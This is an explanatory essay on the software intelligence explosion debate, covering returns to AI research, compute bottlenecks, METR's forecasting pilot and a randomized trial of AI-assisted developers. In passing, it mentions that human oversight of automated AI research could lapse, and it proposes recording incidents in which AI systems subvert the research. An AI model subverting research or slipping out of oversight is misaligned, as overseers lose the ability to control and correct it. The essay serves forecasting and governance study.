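# Evidence That Would Settle the Software Intelligence Explosion Dispute

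## The dispute and the quantities it turns on

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, the improved systems do that work even better, and progress keeps accelerating with no added computing hardware. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and he coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the result. Good did not separate better programs from better chips, but Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). They concluded that if AI took over all AI research and development (R&D) and nobody added hardware, progress could plausibly keep accelerating, though they were not confident of it.

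In this debate, "software" covers the design of neural networks, the methods and data developers use to train them, and the programs around a finished model that let it use tools or work through a long task. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, or compute.

Better hardware would drive an intelligence explosion more slowly than better software, because AI might design a better chip in a week, but manufacturing it and building the data center to house it takes years. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a better training method can go into use almost at once. Holding the supply of chips fixed is a way to ask whether software alone could sustain the acceleration. Few people expect the supply to stay fixed, and new chips would add to the acceleration.

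If the skeptics are right that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely, the pace of AI will stay tied to chips and power plants, which are slow to build and easy to count. If the proponents are right, a company could go from systems that match its researchers to systems far beyond them within months, using machines it already owns. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI rely on controlling hardware, and that rapid software progress would make such measures outdated. Chan and colleagues add that people would have less time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, that human oversight of the research could lapse, and that a modest lead could become a decisive one. Many researchers put the probability of an explosion somewhere between the two camps' estimates. A follow-up model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gave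 about a 60% chance that, after full automation, software alone would compress three or more years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten or more.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. "Recursive self-improvement" is the most common label for AI improving AI, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that people use it in conflicting senses. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, which certainly exists already. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs without people. People who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

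### The feedback loop

If AI systems can do every task of a human AI researcher, from choosing a question to interpreting the results, a company that can train such a system can also run a great many copies of it, because training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by dividing the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that stands in for one researcher's working day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion a day, and models produced about 500,000 in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ a few thousand people on research.

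That figure assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than present ones, and they may well need more at first. Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds of machine thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies of it would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But the compute needed falls as software improves. If the automated researchers double software efficiency, for example, the same hardware can run twice as many of them, or a similar number of more capable ones, and the next round of research begins with more labor than the last.

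Whether the rounds get shorter depends on how much harder each discovery is than the last. Eth and Davidson show this with a toy model in which all progress comes from "papers." One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the third needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, however, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and the next doubling takes a little over a month. If that pattern held forever, the infinite series of doublings would be over in eight months.

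Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The versions differ in whether the number of papers needed for a doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two each time. The threshold is two because the workforce doubles each time.

### Returns to software research

The quantity r, which expresses this balance, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of software efficiency needs twice as much research as the one before, but twice the workforce is available to do it, so doublings arrive at a steady rate. They speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. In the simplest model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

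If r = 1.2, the factor is 2^(−0.167), or 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If r = 0.8, the factor is 2^0.25, or 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% more time. Assuming the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days, the two cases run as follows.

| Doubling | Days, r = 1.2 | Running total | Days, r = 0.8 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
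| 2nd | 27 | 57 | 36 | 66 |
| 3rd | 24 | 81 | 42 | 108 |
| 4th | 21 | 102 | 50 | 159 |
| 5th | 19 | 121 | 60 | 219 |
| 6th | 17 | 137 | 71 | 290 |
| 7th | 15 | 152 | 85 | 375 |

The seventh doubling takes half as long as the first in the accelerating case and almost three times as long in the slowing case. Even the slowing case starts fast enough to deliver nearly seven doublings, more than a hundredfold gain, in its first year. The two paths are hard to tell apart early on, since they reach a sixteenfold improvement only about two months apart.

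Carried on without end, the r = 1.2 column would reach infinite efficiency after 275 days. Nobody expects that. Eth and Davidson take it that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears the best that a given amount of hardware can do, so the practical question is how much progress happens first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a limit of another kind. Each trip around the loop takes some time, because a new model needs training before it can do research, and Ord shows that growth cannot shoot up to infinity at a finite date unless that time itself shrinks toward zero. It could still be faster than exponential. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for a different exponent, so Ord's values are not interchangeable with these.)

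The formula behind the table is also incomplete. Chan and colleagues write the rate of software improvement as proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is research labor. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ captures how much extra labor adds when researchers work in parallel. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises only if λ is greater than β. This is the same threshold as r > 1, with r = λ/β.

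The table assumes λ = 1, so that doubling the workforce doubles the pace, but in practice researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same machines. With the central values that Forethought uses for these two effects, the exponent in the doubling formula is three tenths as large. At r = 1.2, each doubling would then take about 97% as long as the last, and the pace would take 20 doublings to double instead of six. An r above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates, but it is a much weaker guide to how sharply. Most published central estimates of r for AI are above 1, though their error ranges often extend below it.

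### Three objections

Skeptics give three main reasons for expecting the loop to stall.

One objection is that ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Because r already accounts for this effect, measurement could in principle settle the objection. But every existing measurement comes from years when compute was growing quickly. Researchers kept getting larger machines, which gave them new easy improvements to find, and some techniques work well only at large scale. With hardware fixed, researchers might run out of new ideas. For this reason, Eth and Davidson themselves lower their best-guess range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

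Some tasks may also resist automation. AI agents might write code superbly but lack the judgment to choose promising research, in which case progress would be limited by how fast humans can do that part of the job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how this can produce a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose the cost of a model is the sum of two parts and AI can reduce only one of them. Progress is quick while that part is a large share of the cost. Once it is a small share, reducing it further barely lowers the total, and the spurt ends unless AI learns to reduce the other part too.

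The remaining objection is that compute limits progress, and Davidson regards it as the best one. AI researchers find out what works by training models and looking at the results, which takes hardware. Past some point, adding a million more automated researchers would only make the wait for hardware longer. The obvious reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Skeptics answer that the informative experiments are the ones near the size of the largest models, and the share of the hardware they need doesn't fall, because the largest models keep growing.

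Economists have a standard formula for this kind of limit, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. A production function turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The CES version raises each input to a power, takes a weighted average, and then undoes the power:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labor, K is compute for research and Y is the pace of software progress, all measured as multiples of their present levels. α is the weight on compute, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. When ρ is negative they are complements, and as ρ approaches −∞, more of one becomes useless without more of the other.

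Negative values of ρ put a ceiling on Y. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson illustrates this with ρ = −0.2, equal weights and compute fixed at K = 1. The formula becomes Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5). As labor grows without limit, L^(−0.2) approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. With these values, even unlimited research labor, however clever, would make software progress at most about 30 times faster than today.

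The pace approaches the ceiling slowly. Ten times the present labor gives a pace of 2.8, a thousand times gives about 10, and a million times gives about 24. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is 2 at ρ = −1, about 6 at −0.4, and 1,024 at −0.1, and there is no ceiling at zero. Economists' estimates for other industries mostly imply low ceilings, and much of the dispute is about whether those estimates apply to AI research.

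A ceiling of 30 would still allow a dramatic year or two. It limits how fast progress can go at a given moment, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress begins to slow once extra labor stops helping. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would let an explosion get well under way before compute stopped it. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought abundant AI labor might still make overall progress between 2 and 20 times faster.

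### From faster tasks to faster progress

AI systems do not yet do all of the research, so nobody can observe the fully automated loop. The available evidence is about how much AI helps now, and people report that help using at least four different quantities, often calling them all "speedup."

Task speedup is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output across all the tasks of the job. The pace of software progress depends on experiments as well as on people. Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capability improves than in some stated earlier period, whatever the cause. Each of these numbers is usually smaller than the one before it.

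Suppose a researcher spends half the working week on code, and AI makes coding four times faster but helps with nothing else. Kwa (2026) uses a simple rule for this step, in which uplift is the speedup raised to the power of coding's share of the time, so uplift here is 4^0.5, or 2. The rule assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If every project instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, producing the original week's output takes half a week of other work plus an eighth of a week of coding. Uplift is then only 1.6, and it could not exceed 2 even if coding took no time.

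People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. They may do this work many times faster yet gain little from it, so METR (2026) asked the technical workers it surveyed about the value of their output separately from their speed.

Suppose the researchers' uplift is 2. Its effect on software progress depends on the share of labor in software research, as against compute for experiments. Forethought puts that share at a half, so software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Better software is only part of AI progress, though. The rest comes from training on more hardware, which the researchers' uplift does not speed up. If software is half of all progress, the overall rate is 0.5 × 1.41 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.21 times what it was, so a fourfold speedup in keyboard work speeds up AI progress overall by a factor of about 1.2.

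The answer changes with the choice of constants. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, responds to figures that the AI company Anthropic published about its model Mythos Preview. It uses an exponent of 0.55 and attributes two thirds of progress to software.

| | Forethought's constants | Redwood Research's constants |
|---|---|---|
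| Researcher uplift | 2 | 2 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Overall acceleration | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Uplift needed to double overall progress | 9 | 5.3 |

Greenblatt also finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With these, the same uplift of 2 gives an overall acceleration of 1.15 to 1.42. The kind of uplift also matters. Doubling everyone's speed helps more than doubling the headcount, because a larger staff duplicates work. If AI help is more like extra colleagues, Forethought's values reduce the exponent to 0.3 and the overall acceleration to about 1.12.

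Measuring one link therefore does not determine the next. A careful trial could establish a fourfold speedup on coding tasks without showing whether uplift is 2, 1.6 or less. Reasoning backward is no safer. A measured overall acceleration of 1.2 could come from an uplift of 2, or from a company buying chips faster than before with no help from AI.

We also can't tell from today's small speedups how large ones would behave. The exponent of 0.5 is the CES function with ρ = 0, which has no ceiling. At an uplift of 2, it gives a software pace of 1.41, while Davidson's ρ = −0.2, which has a ceiling of 32, gives 1.40. No measurement of today's AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two, though these values of ρ imply very different software paces for a workforce of millions.

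Even a well-established acceleration may not sustain itself. A constant speedup factor of 1.2 makes progress faster but steady, whereas an explosion needs each improvement in AI to bring about enough further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much is enough while people still do part of the research. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, a model that scores one point higher needs software about 15% more efficient. If r is about 1, as they assume, keeping up the old rate of progress from there takes about 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold, though they think it has been rising.

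## What each side says would change its mind

Very few people in this dispute have said in print what result would make them change sides. Most say what they expect and add that the data are poor, though some of their arguments imply predictions that could turn out false. Policy has the same gap. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, people broadly agree that self-improving AI is a security risk, but not on which signals should prompt closer monitoring or a pause in development.

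### Why faster coding moves neither side

A result changes someone's mind to the extent that it was more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. By Bayes' rule, a person's new odds on a hypothesis equal their old odds multiplied by the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a proponent gives a software intelligence explosion a probability of 60% and a skeptic gives it 10%. A trial then finds that AI makes programmers four times faster. Both had put the chance of such a result at 95% if an explosion is coming and 90% if it isn't. The second figure is high because AI could write excellent code and still be unable to choose a research direction. The result multiplies each side's odds by 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, so the proponent moves from 60% to 61% and the skeptic from 10% to 10.5%.

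Suppose software efficiency improves twice as fast for a year at a company whose R&D compute has not grown, and both sides had given this result a 60% chance if an explosion is coming and a 15% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the proponent's probability of an explosion to 86% and the skeptic's to 31%. Another independent result of the same strength would raise the skeptic's to 64%. If the speedup doesn't appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.85, which lowers the proponent's probability to 41% and the skeptic's to 5%.

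The two people have to fix these probabilities before they see the result. Someone who chooses them afterward can call almost anything expected.

### Conditions that participants have stated

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, say that finding that most software improvement comes from better data could lower their credence in a software intelligence explosion. But they add that AI might improve the data too, by filtering it, generating more varied problems or building better training environments. The finding would therefore count heavily against an explosion only if automated researchers could not make the data themselves. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with James Tillman, Davidson argues that automated researchers could get around a shortage of data, so it would not stop the loop.

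Ho and Whitfill also say they would worry less about compute if methods that work in small training runs carried over easily to large ones, because compute might then be less of a bottleneck than people think. Their own results depend heavily on the size of this bottleneck. Their central estimates of r from counts of published papers are above 1, but if compute makes up two thirds of research input and stops growing, each estimate shrinks to a third of its value and falls below 1.

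Greenblatt puts the feasibility of a software intelligence explosion at roughly 50% and says the likelihood depends on what produced recent efficiency gains. By Greenblatt's figures, efficiency grew three- to fourfold a year while research labor grew about 1.6-fold and hardware about fourfold. If nearly all of the gain came from hardware, the returns to labor must be weak and an explosion looks unlikely. An explosion looks much more likely if the gain came from labor, because a modest increase in research effort would then have produced a large improvement. Greenblatt sets a fairly high bar for an explosion, requiring progress to run more than about five years ahead of the existing trend.

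In April 2025, the skeptic Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research speeds up as much as a hundredfold within a few years. In *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert wrote that a basic sign of a slower future would be companies devoting a shrinking share of their compute to research, relative to inference, while rapidly building data centers. If a little more research compute could produce extremely rapid progress, serving customers would be a much lower priority.

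Lambert did not say that a rise in research's share would change his mind, though given his argument it probably should count against him. A rise or a fall would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the share reflects what executives believe about the returns to research, and they may be wrong. A company that expects an explosion may also keep research's share low because it needs this year's customers to pay for next year's chips.

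In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam estimates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He acknowledges that the estimate could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he asks for better data. A loop measured at several times its present strength would presumably remove the main reason for his skepticism.

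People disagree about how strong the feedback loop is now. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that it falls short of sustaining itself by less than a factor of two. So Naam and a proponent could see the same improvement and disagree about whether it had closed a tenth of the gap or most of it.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far AI had accelerated research at Anthropic, and many people revised their timelines in response, including the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who had long stressed how poorly models learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). These revisions are mostly about dates, and someone can expect very capable AI sooner without concluding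 that software alone could sustain the acceleration.

### METR's forecasting pilot

In August 2025 METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a more systematic attempt to find out what would change people's minds. METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question 8 experts with experience in technical AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters," people with outstanding records at predicting events of all kinds.

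The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. METR defined progress by "effective compute," the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to match a newer model. A model trained with twice the compute, using methods that need half as much for the same performance, has four times the effective compute. Participants estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

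The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked what that probability would be if AI systems had passed various tests.

The hypothetical result that brought the two groups together was AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. On that assumption, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, which narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters, whose odds rose by a factor of 2.5, while the experts' odds rose by only 3%. The experts may have expected such systems anyway, or may have thought the real obstacles to a tripling lay elsewhere.

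Results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day each, had little effect on participants' views. Even a score above human performance would have given either group little new information, since many already expected one by 2027. One participant called a score level with the best humans "essentially the baseline scenario at this point." Another put the chance of such a score at 50% or more but expected some training to the test, which would raise the score without improving broader skill. A third pointed out that the tasks leave out novelty and open-ended planning, which matter more for accelerating research.

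METR also asked participants to imagine that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The expert group then thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. This seemingly stronger evidence would therefore have left the two groups further apart than a month-long project would. A skeptic who thinks compute limits progress can accept that AI is as good as any researcher and still expect little acceleration.

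The pilot is small, and METR calls the results only suggestive. On several questions the participants' answers differed by orders of magnitude, so a median could easily shift if one or two people dropped out. The probabilities also predate the AI systems of 2026. The question differed slightly from the one in dispute, because effective compute counts new hardware as well as better software. However, participants thought a sharp acceleration in hardware was unlikely, and they expected the fastest gains in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on text.

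Even if the experts and superforecasters had agreed about acceleration, they would still have disagreed about its consequences. METR asked them about four extreme events, including world energy consumption halving or doubling in one year. The experts gave each event a median probability above 18%, and the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

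### Conditions that follow from the arguments

Davidson has not made a comparable list of results that would refute the case for an explosion, but the case depends on two numbers, r and ρ. It would fail if r were well below 1 from the start of full automation. It would also fail if ρ, which describes how well labor can replace compute, were as low as −1, because that would cap software progress at twice today's pace.

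Innovations that pay off only at large scale could also weaken the case. The podcast from Forethought gives two examples, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and the mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token). If most of the important advances still to come are like these, millions of automated researchers running small experiments would miss them. A record of which past advances researchers could have recognized in small runs would be direct evidence for or against Davidson's position.

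Ord's argument implies a separate test for the most extreme kind of explosion, in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date. That cannot happen if each new model keeps taking months to train. Most proponents' case does not depend on such an explosion, so this evidence would give them no reason to change their minds.

Replying to Lambert in the comments on the 2025 essay, Greenblatt reduced much of their disagreement to two quantities. *AI 2027* assumes that systems able to automate all research engineering would make AI R&D about 5 times faster. It also assumes that unaided humans would then need about five more years to build systems that automate the rest of the research, though in the scenario AI help shortens that time. Greenblatt thought a threefold speedup was more likely, and guessed that Lambert would choose a smaller speedup and a much longer time.

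The acceleration factor could be observed. Once AI has taken over nearly all research engineering at some company, a threefold acceleration of its research would count against Lambert's view, and a 20% acceleration would count against Greenblatt's. Neither Lambert nor Greenblatt has agreed to this test. The five years of unaided work will never be observable, because by then nobody at a leading company will be working unaided.

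In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert writes that a runaway loop needs models that keep producing better models, gains that grow with each generation, and no friction that erodes them. He accepts that AI is now central to building AI, but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. He saw nothing in 2026 to convince him that progress was about to take off.

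Part of the reason is that agents improve one measurable score at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert writes that over 90% of the challenge in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. Company leaders will also keep deciding which projects get the machines.

Lambert's other friction is that each extra agent helps less than the last. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture about work split among processors. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel on N workers, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times faster. If p is 90%, 4 agents make the work 3.1 times faster, 40 make it 8.2 times faster, and 400 make it 9.8 times faster, but no number of agents can make it 10 times faster. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is also skeptical that large swarms of agents would bring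 dramatic gains.

Given this argument, Lambert ought to be surprised if a research group went from 40 agents to 400 and got several times as much useful research. Lambert also doubts that agents good at raising scores will produce a new paradigm, so it ought to be surprising if an AI system found the successor to today's reasoning models. A proponent would reply that Amdahl's law applies to a fixed division of the work. If AI learns to do the 10% that now has to wait for a person, p and the limit both rise.

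Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, boils Naam's case down to claims that future data could contradict:

- AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability speeds up research by less.
- Accelerating progress takes exponentially more compute and money.
- Progress shows no sign of accelerating.

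METR's assessment already casts doubt on the last of these, because it found an acceleration at Anthropic that growth in training compute did not explain. But other skeptics never relied on it. Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but still doubt an explosion, because each unit of progress requires more research spending than the one before. A steeper capability trend would contradict Naam's claim but not theirs. They would have to reconsider if progress sped up while research spending did not.

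### Which observations would separate the two sides

The table lists the predictions that follow from each side's arguments. Few participants have explicitly endorsed these predictions, and the last column is a judgment of how much the predictions differ.

| Observation | If proponents are right | If skeptics are right | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes coding several times faster | Yes | Yes | No |
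| AI beats experts on day-long research tasks with a clear score | Yes | Yes, because developers train for such tasks | Barely |
| AI matches human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | Yes, within a few years | Much later, in the view of those who doubt that research can be automated; possibly soon, in the view of those who stress compute | Yes on automation, no on compute |
| Overall capability improves faster for a year or two | Yes | Possible, from more chips or a temporary spurt | Weakly |
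| Software efficiency improves faster and faster while R&D compute stays flat | Yes | No, it slows down | Strongly |
| Ten times as many research agents share the same compute | Output keeps rising substantially | Output soon levels off | Strongly, if the numbers are large enough |
| Methods found in small experiments work at full scale | Usually | The most important ones often appear only at full scale | Yes |
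| Better data explains most past efficiency gains | Possible, and AI can make the data | Expected by some, and people must supply much of the data | Weakly, until someone shows whether AI can make the data |
| R&D's share of a company's compute | Holds steady or rises | Falls as serving customers takes priority | Somewhat |
| Time between generations of models | Shrinks toward zero in the most extreme case | Stays at months | Only for the most extreme case |

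The observations that would best distinguish between the two views are also the hardest to make. Leading companies are unlikely to freeze their R&D compute for a year to see what their agents can do without more, and if compute and the number of agents grow together, their effects are hard to separate. Ho and Whitfill suggest assigning compute budgets to researchers at random. But a test at the largest scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

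The most direct evidence might also come too late. Lambert's paradigm shift and the month-long project would show whether AI can do all of the research, but the skeptics who stress compute think the loop stalls only after that point. Evidence that changed their minds sooner would have to come from experiments on compute. Full automation would test their view directly, but by then an explosion, if there is one, might already have begun.

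### What outsiders ask companies to record

Davidson and Tillman argue that AI companies already hold the data that would settle these questions and should publish it. In a July 2026 note, two METR researchers who had worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues said that the most uncertain link in the loop is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They said companies had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months, and the Cunningham paper includes a wish list of further facts to publish.

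In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more detailed list, with 14 metrics for companies to track how far they have automated their research. Companies would gather the data through experiments, surveys and their own operating records. The paper describes three measures as fairly straightforward: the number and seniority of human researchers, the division of compute among activities, and the share of R&D spending that goes to compute. It also suggests software that records how researchers spend their time, which would take somewhat more work.

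Companies should also use test results and staff surveys to find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities research. To track whether people still control the process, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies record how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, what AI systems may do without human approval, and any incidents in which AI subverted the research. Four of the metrics concern only this kind of oversight, so they have little bearing on whether an explosion is possible.

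Most of the others measure how much of the research AI is doing, which both sides expect to rise. These measures can also rise for unrelated reasons. The share of spending that goes to compute would go up if AI replaced researchers, but also if the company bought more chips for bigger training runs. Lambert treats a shift toward inference as a sign of a slower future, while Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat a shift toward internal inference as a possible sign of automation. A breakdown of compute therefore has to separate inference for customers from inference for the company's own research agents, or each side could cite the same total as evidence for its view.

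The most directly relevant metric is the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If AI is speeding up research, this reduction should be large and sustained. Combined with records of staff, agents and experiments, it would also give a rough estimate of r. For example, if a company's cumulative research input doubled while its software efficiency quadrupled, r would be 2. If efficiency rose by only 41%, r would be 0.5. The skeptics' main objection would still apply if the company's compute had grown over the same period, so the estimate would also need compute records.

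Companies may not want to publish these figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect them to volunteer strong benchmark results and possibly leave out weak ones. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive measures, including how companies divide their compute, and perhaps release only industry totals. Greenblatt has suggested that companies give an outside institute their figures on efficiency gains, staff and experiment compute, and that the institute publish only the resulting estimate. He thought companies were somewhat unlikely to agree. Meanwhile, outsiders can use public sources to estimate the number of researchers and how companies divide their compute.

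## Randomized trials of developer productivity

Outsiders can measure how much AI speeds up a single task without a company's records. They can run a randomized controlled trial, randomly assigning who may use AI or which tasks people may use it for. With enough tasks, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference in completion time is probably due to the AI. Nearly all the trials relevant to this dispute have been about programming.

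Most early trials found that AI sped up programmers. Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, took 56% less time. Elise Paradis and colleagues measured a 21% time saving in a trial inside a company. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that both trials used artificial tasks, and that the web server probably resembled much of the code in the AI's training data.

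Cui and colleagues studied the ordinary work of 4,867 developers in three field experiments. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that the gain went mostly to junior developers, while senior ones who knew their code well gained little or nothing. One weakness of counting output is that a programmer with AI might split the same work into more "pull requests," the sets of changes that programmers usually submit for colleagues to review before merging them into the project.

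### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid both weaknesses. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. Because the developers defined each task before the random assignment, AI could not improve the result by producing more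 code or pull requests. The developers recorded their screens and reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, a task speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the effect could have been anything from almost nothing to a severe slowdown, but a speedup fitted the data poorly. A plain comparison of average times gave 34% longer. The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, so METR relied on a regression that adjusted for each task's forecast length.

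The developers did not notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% saving and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both groups of tasks. But they misjudged AI's effect. They thought tasks with AI had taken 0.80 times as long as unaided work, when the actual figure was 1.19, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

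### Why AI slowed the developers down

The developers could work without AI whenever they expected it not to help, so it should not have slowed them much if their expectations were accurate. Judging by screen recordings, they used it on about five in six of the tasks where it was allowed. METR therefore lists overoptimism about AI among the five possible causes of the slowdown, out of 21 it considered, for which it found supporting evidence.

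The other four factors concern how well the tools suited the work. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and old. Much of the important knowledge about them was unwritten, so the AI did not have it. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

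METR found evidence against several less interesting explanations for the slowdown. Developers rarely broke the rules, with 3 violations in 54 recordings. Those who used much the same editor with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, and other statistical methods gave similar results. Ten possible causes remained unclear. For instance, some developers may have overused AI because they were in an experiment, or accepted slower work because it took less effort. People who relied heavily on AI may also have been less willing to sign up, a problem that became much worse in the next trial. The sample was too small to confirm any single cause, and METR warned against relying on any one of them.

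The confidence interval covers chance variation within the trial, but a trial with other programmers, projects or tools might have a different true effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumed that effects vary between such trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, repeated trials could plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even if AI did not improve. The reanalysis still put the probability of an average slowdown at 66% to 79%. The trial's sixteen developers were enough to show that AI did not help everyone, but not to establish its effect on programmers in general.

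### How the two sides used the result

Skeptics used the trial mainly as a reason to distrust people's reports about their own productivity. In November 2025, *wunan's shortform*, on LessWrong, cited Anthropic researchers' estimates that the model Opus 4.5 made their research two to three times faster. One reader didn't believe the estimates, citing METR's trial, and said a true effect above 50% would be surprising. If Anthropic's staff overstated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as METR's developers, a reported doubling would really be a gain of about a third. However, nobody has shown that the same factor applies to both groups.

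Someone can distrust self-reports without being skeptical about an explosion. Hjalmar Wijk, who was first author of the RE-Bench paper and wrote the posts that wunan quoted, also suspected that the staff's figures were inflated, but objected that Anthropic had published very little evidence ruling out a dramatic acceleration of AI research in the near future.

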